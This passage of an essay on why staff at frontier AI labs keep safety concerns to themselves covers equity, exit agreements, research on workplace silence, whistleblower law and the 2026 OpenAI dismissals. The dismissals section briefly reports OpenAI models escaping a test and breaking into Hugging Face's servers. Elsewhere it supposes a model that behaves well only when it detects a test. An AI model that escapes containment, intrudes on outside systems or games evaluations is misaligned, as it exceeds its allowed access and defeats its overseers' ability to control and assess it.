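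Even then, employees may not be able to choose when to sell. In July Anthropic was considering requiring every employee to sell shares on a schedule fixed in advance, a rule that large listed companies rarely apply even to executives (董, in *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例*). The aim was to prevent insider trading at a company whose staff know a great deal. An employee on such a schedule couldn't sell all her shares the week before she published a criticism, and without a schedule, selling then might be illegal.

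*The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff held about 1.8 billion options with an average purchase price of $2.91, plus 1.1 billion other awards. At $83 a share, these were worth nearly a quarter of a trillion dollars. The company had about 5,300 employees, and one outside estimate put up to 2,800 of them above $10 million each.

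Equity has given staff much less control than money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of employee shares that carry votes on only a few matters, and a company owned by the seven founders that has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder questions. Staff who dislike a safety decision therefore can't outvote the founders, however many shares they own.

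### How each kind of holding affects the choice

Unvested equity lowers *E*, the exit payoff in the bargaining model, because an employee forfeits it when she leaves. It also makes speaking risky, since she usually forfeits it if the company dismisses her. She keeps her vested equity, but if she can't sell it freely, she depends on the company for a chance to sell, possibly for years after she leaves. Holders of either kind also lose money if criticism lowers the share price.

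Suppose an employee joins a private lab with a grant worth $4 million (the numbers here are invented). The grant vests evenly over four years, with the first instalment after six months. The lab goes public when she has worked there for three years. She sells a tenth of her vested shares on the first day of trading and the rest of her vested shares when the lock-up ends six months later. The share price never changes, and she pays no tax. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

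| Time since joining | Cash from sales | Vested but unsellable | Unvested | Cost to her of a 1% price fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0.040 |
| 2 years | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.040 |
| 3 years, just after listing | 0.3 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.037 |
| 3½ years, after the lock-up | 3.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

If she thinks that speaking publicly carries a 10% chance of dismissal, her expected loss of unvested equity is $400,000 at four months, $200,000 at two years and $50,000 after the lock-up. Each of these is more than she would lose from a 1% fall in the share price, and few critics could cause even that. Anthropic's shares fell 21% from their opening price of $111.50 on 19 November to $87.64 at the close two trading days later. But a 1% fall would cost Anthropic's staff as a group about $2.4 billion, or around $450,000 each on average, so a critic who did move the price would annoy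 thousands of colleagues.

The table overstates the cost of leaving for some people and understates it for others. If the employee leaves after two years, she forfeits $2 million, which would have vested at $1 million a year. If a rival lab offers her the same grant she started with, that also vests at $1 million a year, so moving costs her almost nothing. If she goes to a regulator or a non-profit, she loses the full $2 million. Equity therefore does much less to deter her from joining a competitor than from taking a job where she could criticise the industry freely.

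A rising share price can increase the value of an employee's unvested shares even as vesting reduces their number. Suppose the price has tripled by the end of her second year. Her unvested shares are now worth $6 million, more than the whole grant was worth when she joined, and the rival would have to offer three times as much to match them as it would have at the original price. Anthropic's valuation went from about $4 billion to $965 billion in roughly three years, so the value of its early employees' unvested shares grew much faster than vesting reduced it.

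### OpenAI's exit papers in May 2024

Vested equity normally belongs to the employee, but before May 2024, employees who left OpenAI could still lose it. They received profit participation units, a claim on the company's future profits, which they could sell only at events the company ran. The papers they signed on joining required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their units, including vested ones.

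A general release is usually a promise not to sue over past events, so few people gave the line much thought. When employees resigned, they found that the release was a long contract with a lifelong non-disparagement clause, a ban on interfering with the company's business and a requirement to keep the agreement itself secret. Those who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the sales events, leaving even those who kept their units with equity they couldn't sell and that was therefore worth little.

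Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would handle advanced AI responsibly, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's exit agreement. He expected to lose his equity, which he estimated made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. His refusal left him free to criticise the company and to say that the agreement existed.

Kelsey Piper described the terms in Vox on 17 May, the week Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Several former employees told Piper that, if true, this would be a big change of policy. Sam Altman wrote the next day that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. On 23 May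 OpenAI told former employees in writing that it would not cancel their vested units, and it released them from their non-disparagement clauses unless the clauses bound both sides.

A court might not have enforced the clause. In 2023 the US labour board had ruled against severance agreements that broadly forbid criticism, though its ruling rested on the right to organise and doesn't protect managers. But even an unenforceable clause can deter people, because few would risk most of their savings on a lawsuit against a company with far more lawyers.

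The episode matters for the theory because an employer usually loses most of its power over a critic who resigns. Here that power lasted for life, and the secrecy requirement hid it from outsiders, who could easily have assumed that employees who left quietly in earlier years were content. Kokotajlo's case also shows that the threat of losing equity does not silence everyone. He believed he was giving up nearly everything his family had, and he kept it only because the company backed down.

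### The terms by 2026

OpenAI's promise on vested equity has removed the harshest threat, and 李 reports that both former and current employees could sell in the 2026 buyback. But the company still decides when such sales happen. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 but has not announced a date, so former staff still depend on it to turn their shares into cash, though less than in 2024.

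Anthropic had a milder version of the problem. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote on LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had never tied vested equity to silence, but that its standard severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses. He said Anthropic was removing the clauses, would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns, and would let people disclose that they had signed them. The listing has since further reduced Anthropic's leverage over former employees, because once the lock-up ends they can sell their shares through any stockbroker without the company's help.

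Google DeepMind pays its staff partly in shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which they can sell on the stock market after vesting. Google has little power over equity they already own, though it can still dismiss them before the rest vests. The reforms at the other two labs didn't cover unvested equity either.

### Stock options and whistleblowing at other companies

Some evidence suggests that companies use equity to keep ordinary staff quiet, and that it works. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, studied firms accused of publishing false accounts. Misreporting usually inflates the share price, so an employee who exposes it reduces the value of her options.

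The sample covered 784 shareholder legal actions against 663 firms over alleged misreporting between 1996 and 2011. The researchers compared each firm's option grants to ordinary employees during the misreporting with its grants in other years, and with grants at similar firms that were not accused. From the start of the violation to its discovery, the accused firms granted options equal to an average of 2.49% of their shares, compared with 1.62% at the similar firms. Fortune (2017) reports a smaller increase of 14%, presumably because that figure adjusts for other differences between firms. Among the accused firms, those that granted more options were more likely to avoid a whistleblowing allegation.

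This correlation has other possible explanations. Executives at firms with overpriced shares may grant options because they are a cheap way to pay people. In his published discussion of the paper, the accounting professor Richard Sloan called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects. The sample also includes only firms that somebody eventually accused. If options ever kept employees so quiet that nobody found out, the firm would be missing from the data, and the study would understate the effect.

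A related finding makes it a little less likely that firms grant options just because they are a cheap way to pay staff. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that when ordinary employees received more options, their firms did more to make reported profits look better, mainly by changing real business decisions. Neither a shortage of cash nor overpriced shares explained the pattern, and it was weaker where outsiders monitored the firm more closely. Equity may therefore affect what staff do at work as well as what they report.

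Reporting false accounts differs in important ways from raising concerns about AI safety. False accounts are illegal, and an employee can often prove them with a document, whereas a researcher who thinks her lab tested a model too briefly is usually making a judgement about something lawful. American law also offers financial rewards for reporting securities fraud, but no equivalent for reporting that a model is dangerous. But ordinary employees hold much larger equity stakes at a lab. The 2.9 billion options and other awards held by Anthropic's staff equal more than a fifth of its shares outstanding. These built up over years, so they aren't directly comparable with the study's percentages, but the incentive to protect the share price is hardly smaller.

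### Banked wealth, charity and long-term stakes

Equity can also make speaking easier. An employee who has sold $8 million of shares can afford to lose her job, while a new colleague with a mortgage and no vested equity can't. If each also has $2 million of unvested shares, those shares are a fifth of her wealth but nearly all of her colleague's. Wealth also pays for kinds of voice that most people can't afford, such as the OpenAI employees' political donations.

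If money were the main restraint, long-serving staff should speak far more often than recent hires, and they should speak more after each large share sale. Nobody seems to have checked this, although researchers could sort the signatories of open letters by the date they joined. The effect may not be large, since some of Thomson's colleagues in the 1960s were already rich and still kept quiet about Vietnam. Long-serving staff also tend to have more influence to protect, which would make them less likely to speak.

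Pledging shares to charity can make their price matter more to an employee who cares about the charities, even though she personally has less to lose if it falls. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme, according to Canelakes, and the company adds three shares for every one pledged by longer-serving employees, or one for one for newer staff. If a longer-serving employee pledges 10,000 shares, the company adds 30,000. A $10 fall in the price then costs her charities $400,000, four times what she would have lost by keeping her shares.

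Equity creates a tension for safety-minded staff who donate to AI safety work, because they can sincerely believe that protecting the share price protects the research it will pay for. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake into a non-profit to avoid profiting personally, as AsiaOne notes. That removes their personal financial interest, but the non-profit still benefits from a higher share price. The founders' promise to give away 80% of their equity is a weaker safeguard, because the company's filing describes it as voluntary and revocable.

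A stake in the lab may also make employees care about safety for longer. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out an argument that executives paid in stock should be more willing to report fraud, because a company keeps its value only if it stops fraud before it gets out of control. The same could apply to a lab whose model might cause a disaster next year. An employee under a lock-up has particular reason to worry, because she can't sell her shares before the disaster happens.

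That work acknowledges that the existing evidence mostly goes against this, citing Call and colleagues among others. The two effects may apply at different times. Equity could encourage internal voice before an accident, because shareholders gain if somebody fixes the fault. It could discourage public voice after an accident that the public hasn't heard about, because shareholders then gain if nobody mentions it. Equity offers little protection against the worst outcomes, because if the company helped to kill everyone, its shareholders would be dead and no worse off for having owned its shares rather than others.

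### Whether equity changes what people believe

Equity may also change an employee's opinion of her lab, as well as her willingness to voice it. She wants to believe the lab is careful, because otherwise she would have to give up the money or feel bad about keeping it, so she may look harder for reassuring evidence than for alarming evidence. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning.

An employee whom equity has persuaded that nothing is wrong has no concern to withhold. She would give the same reassuring answer in a confidential survey, and protecting whistleblowers would make no difference to her. The stock-option studies can't show whether equity silences employees or persuades them, because they measure behaviour. Employees at the misreporting firms might have known that the accounts were false and kept quiet, or they might have convinced themselves that the accounts were fine.

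Experiments show that self-interest can distort judgement quite quickly. In 1995 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the same file on a road accident and made one the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Before bargaining over a settlement, both had to predict the judge's award, with an incentive to be accurate. People who learned their roles before reading the file evidently read the evidence in their own favour. The two sides' predictions diverged much further than when people learned their roles afterwards, and 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6%.

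Cheng, Raina and Xiong found something similar outside the laboratory in 2014. They studied the personal home purchases and sales of about 400 managers who packaged or invested in American mortgages before the crash of 2008. If these managers had expected the crash, they should have sold their homes or at least stopped buying. They did neither, and many increased their exposure to housing. They seem to have believed what they told their clients. This doesn't prove that their pay caused the belief, because optimists about housing may have been more likely to take those jobs.

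The same selection problem arises at the labs, because people who think a company is reckless are less likely to join it. Its staff would therefore be unusually trusting even if none of them received shares. Large holdings also don't stop people from believing that AI is dangerous, since many of Anthropic's employees say publicly that it is. Motivated reasoning would more plausibly affect the narrower belief that the danger comes from the race and that one's own lab makes the race safer. Many staff do believe this, but it may be true, so their financial interest in believing it isn't enough reason to dismiss it.

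A lab could use its own records to test whether equity lowers employees' estimates of the risk their lab poses. Two researchers who join a few weeks apart, one just before a funding round and one just after, may do the same work but hold options worth very different amounts. Which of them joined first is largely luck. An outside survey firm could confidentially ask many such pairs how likely their own lab is to cause a catastrophe. If the researcher with the more valuable options in each pair consistently gave a lower answer, equity would be the most likely reason.

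## Fear of punishment and the belief that speaking is useless

An employee who owned no shares could still have good reasons to keep quiet about her lab. Studies of silence at work repeatedly find two beliefs behind it: that speaking up is dangerous and that it is useless. In the first section's inequality, an employee speaks if *pG* is greater than *c*. Fear raises her estimate of *c*, what she would lose by speaking, and believing that speaking is useless lowers her estimate of *p*, the chance that it will change anything.

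Reducing only the fear of punishment, or only the belief that speaking is useless, may not be enough to get an employee to speak. Suppose the change she wants is worth 100 to her, speaking would do her 5 in harm, and she thinks she has a 1% chance of success. Her expected gain is only 1, so she says nothing. If a new law reduces the harm to 2, it still exceeds her expected gain. If instead her managers become more receptive and her chance rises to 4%, she expects to gain 4, which is still less than 5. If both happen, she expects to gain 4 and lose 2, so she speaks.

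### How silence becomes collective

In *Organizational Silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) asked why whole workforces sometimes keep quiet about problems that nearly everyone knows about. They attributed this to a "climate of silence", in which most employees believe that speaking up is futile or dangerous.

In their account, employees' silence starts with managers. Many managers dislike criticism, especially from subordinates. They may also assume that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Managers who think this way keep decisions to themselves, give staff few ways to raise concerns and react badly to dissent. Employees then tell each other what happened to them, so a whole team learns what to expect from one person's bad experience, including colleagues who have never tried to raise a concern.

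The belief that speaking is useless is hard to change, because when nobody speaks, nobody finds out whether the managers would have listened. The managers, meanwhile, take the silence for agreement. Even a new manager who wants criticism may get none for a while.

This theory offered no new data and fits frontier labs only in part. Their researchers argue with each other all the time, and some executives say they want dissent. But a lab could have open arguments about training methods and still have a climate of silence about release dates.

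Three years later, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). Thirty-four (85%) said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Twelve feared that others would label them or think badly of them, 11 feared damaging a relationship, ten thought that speaking would achieve nothing, and nine feared retaliation. Some gave several reasons. The sample is small, but it suggests that people worry about their reputation at least as much as about their job. Neel Nanda's fear that executives would see safety researchers as troublemakers is a worry about reputation.

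The belief that speaking is useless may also be more common than managers suppose. Detert, Burris and Harrison reported in 2010 that about a quarter of respondents to an American survey had held back routine suggestions to avoid wasting their time, rather than out of fear of reprisals.

### Untested assumptions about risk

People often judge speaking to be risky without any direct evidence about their own boss. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, started from interviews with 190 employees of a large high-technology company. In three further studies they turned what they had heard into survey questions and checked whether the answers predicted silence. They found five common assumptions:

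- The boss identifies with the current way of doing things and will take criticism of it personally.
- An employee should not raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- She should not go over her boss's head.
- She should not embarrass the boss in front of others.
- People who speak up damage their careers.

Employees who held these assumptions more strongly kept quiet more often, even after the researchers controlled for personality and working conditions. Each assumption is sometimes correct, but people apply it automatically, even to a boss who would welcome the objection.

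The assumption about solid data is particularly restrictive in AI safety, because nobody can have solid data on a catastrophe that hasn't happened. A researcher who suspects that a model behaves well only when it detects a test may also need weeks of computing time to show it, and she may first have to persuade her managers to approve that time. If she waits until she can prove her case, the lab may already have released the model.

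Detert and Edmondson had described the same company in an earlier article for managers. Employees there told stories about people who had said something sensitive in a meeting and were suddenly gone. These stories frightened people even though hardly anyone could check them.

### Voice and silence have partly different causes

Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, pooled earlier studies and surveyed the same employees repeatedly. They found that how much people spoke up only weakly predicted how much they held back, so whatever makes people speak more may not make them withhold less.

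Employees can speak up more and also withhold more. Suppose one researcher has ten concerns in a month, raises six and withholds four. A colleague has one concern and raises it. The first researcher raises more concerns than her colleague and also withholds more.

Employees' sense that they could make a difference was more closely tied to how much they spoke, while psychological safety, the belief that colleagues and managers won't punish or humiliate someone for speaking, was more closely tied to how little they withheld. A lab that promises not to punish anyone may therefore hear about some of the problems its staff have withheld, but staff won't necessarily look for more unless they see that earlier reports changed something.

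In a later review, *Employee Voice and Silence* (2023), Morrison also treated voice and silence as distinct. The review, like nearly all the research it covers, is about employees who speak to somebody inside the organisation. It contains very little about people who talk to a journalist.

### What carries over to public speech

Fear of punishment carries over easily to public criticism, because an employee who criticises her lab in public risks everything she would risk by annoying her manager, and more. The company can dismiss her, sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement or warn other employers about her. The rule against embarrassing the boss in front of others also applies more strongly when the criticism appears in a newspaper.

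The belief that speaking is useless carries over less well from silence at work to silence in public, because a different audience decides whether public speech works. A researcher who concludes that her managers will never listen has less reason to object in a meeting but possibly more reason to talk to a legislator. She will stay silent in both places only if she also thinks that outsiders can't or won't act.

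Some evidence suggests that reporting wrongdoing outside a company is both riskier and more effective than reporting it internally. Dworkin and Baucus (1998), in *Internal vs. External Whistleblowers*, compared 33 people whose employers had wrongfully fired them for reporting wrongdoing. Those who had gone outside the company suffered more extensive retaliation but did more to change its conduct. They also tended to have stronger evidence, which may explain part of their success. Because the sample contains only people who lost their jobs, it can't show how often speaking leads to dismissal.

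### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. What they did remains in dispute. The case matters here mainly for what their colleagues could learn from it.

It began with two events that summer. In July OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and made Korbak its technical contact. Balesni also worked on the investigation. On 1 September, the news site The Information described a technique behind OpenAI's new Astra model that reportedly improves the model's performance but makes its reasoning harder for people to see.

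OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which draws on the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that security staff met the researchers later that month, had each unlock a personal phone and asked to read their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected the researchers had passed details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) says their chats with Greenblatt reportedly deleted messages automatically.

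OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations of its rules on information (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026), but it gave no specifics. In a public statement on 9 October, it added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

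The researchers give three separate accounts. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which he says was his job. Wang says the company objected to her opening an executive's email. She had received access to the account for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it had not. She says she clicked on a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning visible. He says senior people at OpenAI supported the work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

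In their joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also deny that they were The Information's source. They point out that the article damaged their own efforts to limit models whose reasoning nobody can monitor.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute, and outsiders can't settle it. OpenAI had reason to be nervous about secrets, since only weeks earlier one of its engineers had been under arrest on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room. A security team will naturally see disappearing messages as concealment, although plenty of people use them out of habit. But Korbak's and Wang's accounts of what OpenAI told them have little to do with the suspected leak. The company may have been looking for excuses, or its search for one offence may have turned up others.

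According to the letter, the dismissals and the way people talked about them "made our former colleagues afraid to speak". Wang went further on social media, warning that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". This is plausible, but the letter's writers had left the company a week earlier, gave no figures and had an interest in showing that their dismissal did harm. Some OpenAI employees evidently kept talking, since the Axios article of late November drew on sources at the company, but they spoke anonymously, which is consistent with fear.

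Wang's history suggests that OpenAI does not punish all criticism. She publicly questioned the company's Pentagon contract early in the year and kept her job for months afterwards, as did Leo Gao. OpenAI seems more willing to let employees voice opinions in public than move information without approval. If employees have noticed this, it would help explain why they criticise military contracts more freely than safety tests.

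Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, took up the case on 29 October. They asked Sam Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. One question was whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns.

Their letter also contains an example of futility. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time, according to the letter, which cites the *New York Times*. Constantin reports that in October OpenAI replayed the incident with its new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The two employees had apparently used internal voice as a company would wish, about a problem that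 turned out to be serious, but without success.

A colleague who hears this story might conclude that warnings are useless, or that managers will take the next warning more seriously because the last one proved right. OpenAI did add monitoring after the breach, but an employee who wants to prevent accidents will take little comfort from managers who listen after an accident has happened.

### How unclear rules silence people

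Even if OpenAI dismissed the three for entirely good reasons, their colleagues could reasonably have become more afraid, because they didn't know the reasons and had to allow for bad ones.

Suppose a researcher starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that her company punishes people for raising safety concerns. She reckons that a company of that kind has a 30% chance of dismissing several well-known safety researchers in a given year, and that an innocent company has a 5% chance of doing so for some other reason. When the dismissals happen, the probability that she works for the punishing kind rises to

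(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 40%.

She still thinks the company is probably innocent, but her estimate of the danger has quadrupled, and that may be enough to keep her quiet.

Proof of a real leak would bring her estimate back down. But the company may be unable to publish that proof, because it could contain the secrets the company wants to protect, and employers seldom discuss dismissals in detail. So an innocent company can frighten its staff without meaning to and then find it hard to reassure them.

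Earlier cases at OpenAI left similar doubts. In April 2024 the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In early 2026 it fired the safety executive Ryan Beiermeister (Tech Brew, 2026). A few weeks earlier, she had objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch point out that hardly anyone can prove such a firing was retaliation, and that colleagues decide for themselves why it happened.

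Uncertainty about the rule itself has a separate effect. Suppose everything a researcher might discuss with an outside expert is ranked from 1 (published work) to 10 (the design of an unreleased model), and her company allows anything up to level 6. If she knows this, she talks freely up to that level.

Now suppose the company becomes vague about the limit, and she thinks it is equally likely to be any whole number from 3 to 9. Her average guess is still 6, but a conversation at level 6 has a 43% chance of breaking the rule, because the limit could be 3, 4 or 5. At level 4 the chance is still 14%. If she will accept no more than a 10% chance, she stops at level 3. She now avoids discussing half of what the company allows, although nobody has forbidden it or punished anyone for it.

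The three researchers write that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for sudden dismissal, everyone is "left guessing where the line is". They say OpenAI was writing its policies on the Hugging Face investigation while the investigation was under way. They ask the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which it could do without admitting fault over the dismissals.

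Vague limits can affect research papers as well as conversations. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish work on the risks of artificial general intelligence, and that the communications and lobbying departments had gained influence over which work was considered fit to publish. A researcher who can't predict what those departments will accept may choose a safer topic before anyone rejects their paper.

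If unclear rules about information are the main problem, contact with outside safety groups should have fallen sharply after October while arguments inside OpenAI continued much as before. If staff fear any kind of dissent, internal arguments should have fallen too. OpenAI could check this from its own records, although employees who had just seen their colleagues' phones searched might be reluctant to take part.

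### What confidentiality forbids

Lab employees promise not to disclose the company's confidential information. This promise is narrower than a non-disparagement clause, such as the one in OpenAI's exit papers before May 2024, because employees can still say what they think of the company. However, they often cannot give the facts that would support their opinion.

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets an employee reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. This exception doesn't cover disclosures to reporters or disclosures about dangers that are legal.

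### Legal protection as of December 2026

Whistleblower laws are meant to make speaking up less risky by forbidding retaliation. They differ in whom they protect, which concerns qualify and where an employee may report them.

| Law | Who is covered | What kind of concern | Is speaking to the press protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | No |
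| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | Suspected breaches of the law | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US) | Staff of listed companies | Fraud against shareholders and related offences | No |
| Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | AI employees, and contractors in the defence-bill version | Breaches of the law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | No, and not yet law |
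| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Yes, on conditions |
| Public Interest Disclosure Act (UK) | Employees and many other workers | Several kinds, including danger to health or safety | Yes, on stricter conditions |

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and is the only one of the American laws in force written for frontier labs. It protects a safety employee who reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Her report must be about either a violation of the act, such as her lab not following its published safety framework, or a danger from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

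According to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened other safeguards. An engineer who isn't responsible for safety but happens to find a dangerous result may have no protection under the act. She could still use California's general whistleblower law, but only if she has reason to think the company did something illegal.

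SB 53 would probably not have helped the three OpenAI researchers much, even if their account is entirely accurate. Their jobs concerned safety, so they may well have qualified for its protection. But the act protects reports to officials and to people inside the company, and METR and Greenblatt are neither. Much of the cooperation between labs and outside safety experts is unprotected for the same reason.

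Anthropic's staff gained another protection as a side effect of the company's listing in November, which brought them under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Congress passed the act in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. If Anthropic told investors it had run safety tests that it had skipped, an employee who reported this to a regulator as fraud might be protected, but one who only thought the tests were too weak would not be. Alphabet's staff already had this protection, and OpenAI's will get it if the company lists.

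The act does not protect disclosures to newspapers. Boeing dismissed two auditors who had told a Seattle newspaper about what they saw as weak controls on the company's financial reporting. In 2011 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against them, because the act lists whom an employee may report to and the list does not include the press.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would fill the largest gap in American whistleblower law. Federal law mostly protects private-sector workers only when they report particular kinds of offence, but many of the things safety-minded staff fear most are legal. The bill would protect an employee who reasonably believes she is reporting a substantial and specific danger, whether or not anyone has broken the law. Sayidali and colleagues, who want Congress to pass a stronger version, note that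 a similar standard has covered federal employees for decades and that courts have not required a catastrophe to meet it.

They use the Hugging Face breach as an example. If an employee had foreseen it and told a government body, it is unclear whether current law would have protected her. Because the breach killed nobody, a warning about it alone might also have fallen short of SB 53's threshold.

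In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. The draft Great American AI Act has its own version of these protections. None of these proposals had become law by early December, when lawmakers were still deciding what to put in the defence bill. Grassley's text would protect reports inside the company and to the authorities, but not interviews with journalists.

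European law goes further. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and the European Commission's AI Office runs an anonymous channel for reporting them. Employees may go public if they have already reported to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action within the time limit, usually three months. They may also go public straight away if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or that reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success.

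The EU whistleblower directive treats fear and futility as legitimate reasons for speaking in public, whereas American law mostly does not. But the directive only covers employees who report a breach of EU law, and most employees of the big American labs work in California, where it won't protect them.

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and British law protects safety-minded staff there better in one respect. It covers workers who reasonably believe that somebody's health or safety is in danger, even if nobody has broken a law. A disclosure to the press must be reasonable in the circumstances and not made for personal gain. In most cases, the worker must also have raised the matter with the employer or a regulator first, or have had good reason to expect punishment or a cover-up. Nobody can be sure how a tribunal would apply these rules to a forecast about future AI systems.

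A law lowers *c* only as far as employees trust it. An employee whom a lab fires illegally may win in court years later, after paying for lawyers and missing the work she cared about. The company can usually give another reason for firing her, as OpenAI did with Beiermeister. SB 53 helps a little, because once an employee shows that her report contributed to her firing, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway.

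### The companies' own channels

The labs also make promises to employees who raise concerns. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, published in October 2024, lets staff go to a manager, the legal or personnel departments or an anonymous hotline. It forbids retaliation and confirms their right to report to government agencies. Anthropic's safety policy of the same month promised an anonymous way to report suspected breaches of it, with a route to the board if the complaint concerned the official in charge. Google's code of conduct forbids retaliation against people who report possible violations of it. None of these policies gives employees a general right to take confidential safety concerns to the press.

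Most of these channels work best for an employee who thinks someone has broken a rule. An employee who thinks the rule itself is too weak has no violation to report. Suppose a lab's policy requires two weeks of testing and she believes the model needs two months. The lab can investigate her complaint honestly, find that it tested for two weeks and close the case.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel for reporting the catastrophic dangers and breaches it covers. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and brief senior officers and directors every quarter. The monthly update is sensible because it is one of the few legal rules that address the belief that speaking is useless as well as the fear of punishment. An employee who hears what became of her report can tell whether anyone read it, although the act can't make the company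 agree with her.

Anonymity protects her less than it seems to. If six people ran the test she is complaining about, her managers can narrow the source to those six without investigating, and her description of the problem may identify her. The people with the most important information about a model often work in teams of about this size. A company could protect them better by letting a trusted outsider collect concerns from many teams and pass them on together, but the outsider would need to know confidential details. After October, employees would want clear written permission before sharing those details.

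## How loyalty to team and mission affects speaking

An employee with no shares and no fear of punishment might still stay silent in public because she likes her colleagues and believes in the lab's mission. Hirschman expected this kind of loyalty to make people speak up. Later research only partly supports him, and suggests that the effect of loyalty depends largely on what the employee is loyal to.

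### The price of getting in

One of Hirschman's more specific predictions was about people who had to endure a lot to join an organisation. He drew on a 1959 experiment by Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills, in which 63 college women joined a discussion group about sex. Some first had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to the experimenter, some read milder words, and some read nothing. They all then listened to a discussion that the experimenters had made as dull as they could. The women who had read the obscene material rated it more highly than the others did. The usual explanation is that people find it uncomfortable to believe they suffered for something worthless, so they persuade themselves that it was worth it.

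Hirschman accepted that such members would be slow to notice an organisation's decline, but doubted they would stay quiet for good. Once the decline is too obvious to explain away, the only way left to justify their sacrifice is to make the organisation better. He therefore expected them to start complaining later than other members, but to complain harder. He and the psychologists Philip Zimbardo and Mark Snyder designed an experiment to test this, but the book contains only the design.

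Frontier labs hire selectively, but some safety-minded staff went through much more than interviews to join. A researcher may have spent years retraining, turned down an academic post and told sceptical friends that joining a lab was the best way to reduce the danger from AI. If she later decides that the lab is reckless, she also has to admit that her friends were right. On Hirschman's reasoning, she will stay silent about the first few cuts to the testing period because she has convinced herself that they aren't a concern. After that, she will object more fiercely than her colleagues.

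There are two reasons to doubt that the prediction carries over to lab employees. Aronson and Mills's participants got only a boring discussion in return for their embarrassment, whereas a lab employee gets a very good salary and interesting work. Those easily explain why she joined, so she has less need to persuade herself that the lab is admirable. The experimenters also assigned the hard test at random, but people who give up a lot to join a lab probably cared more about its mission to begin with, and that alone could make them the loudest critics later.

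### When loyalty keeps people quiet

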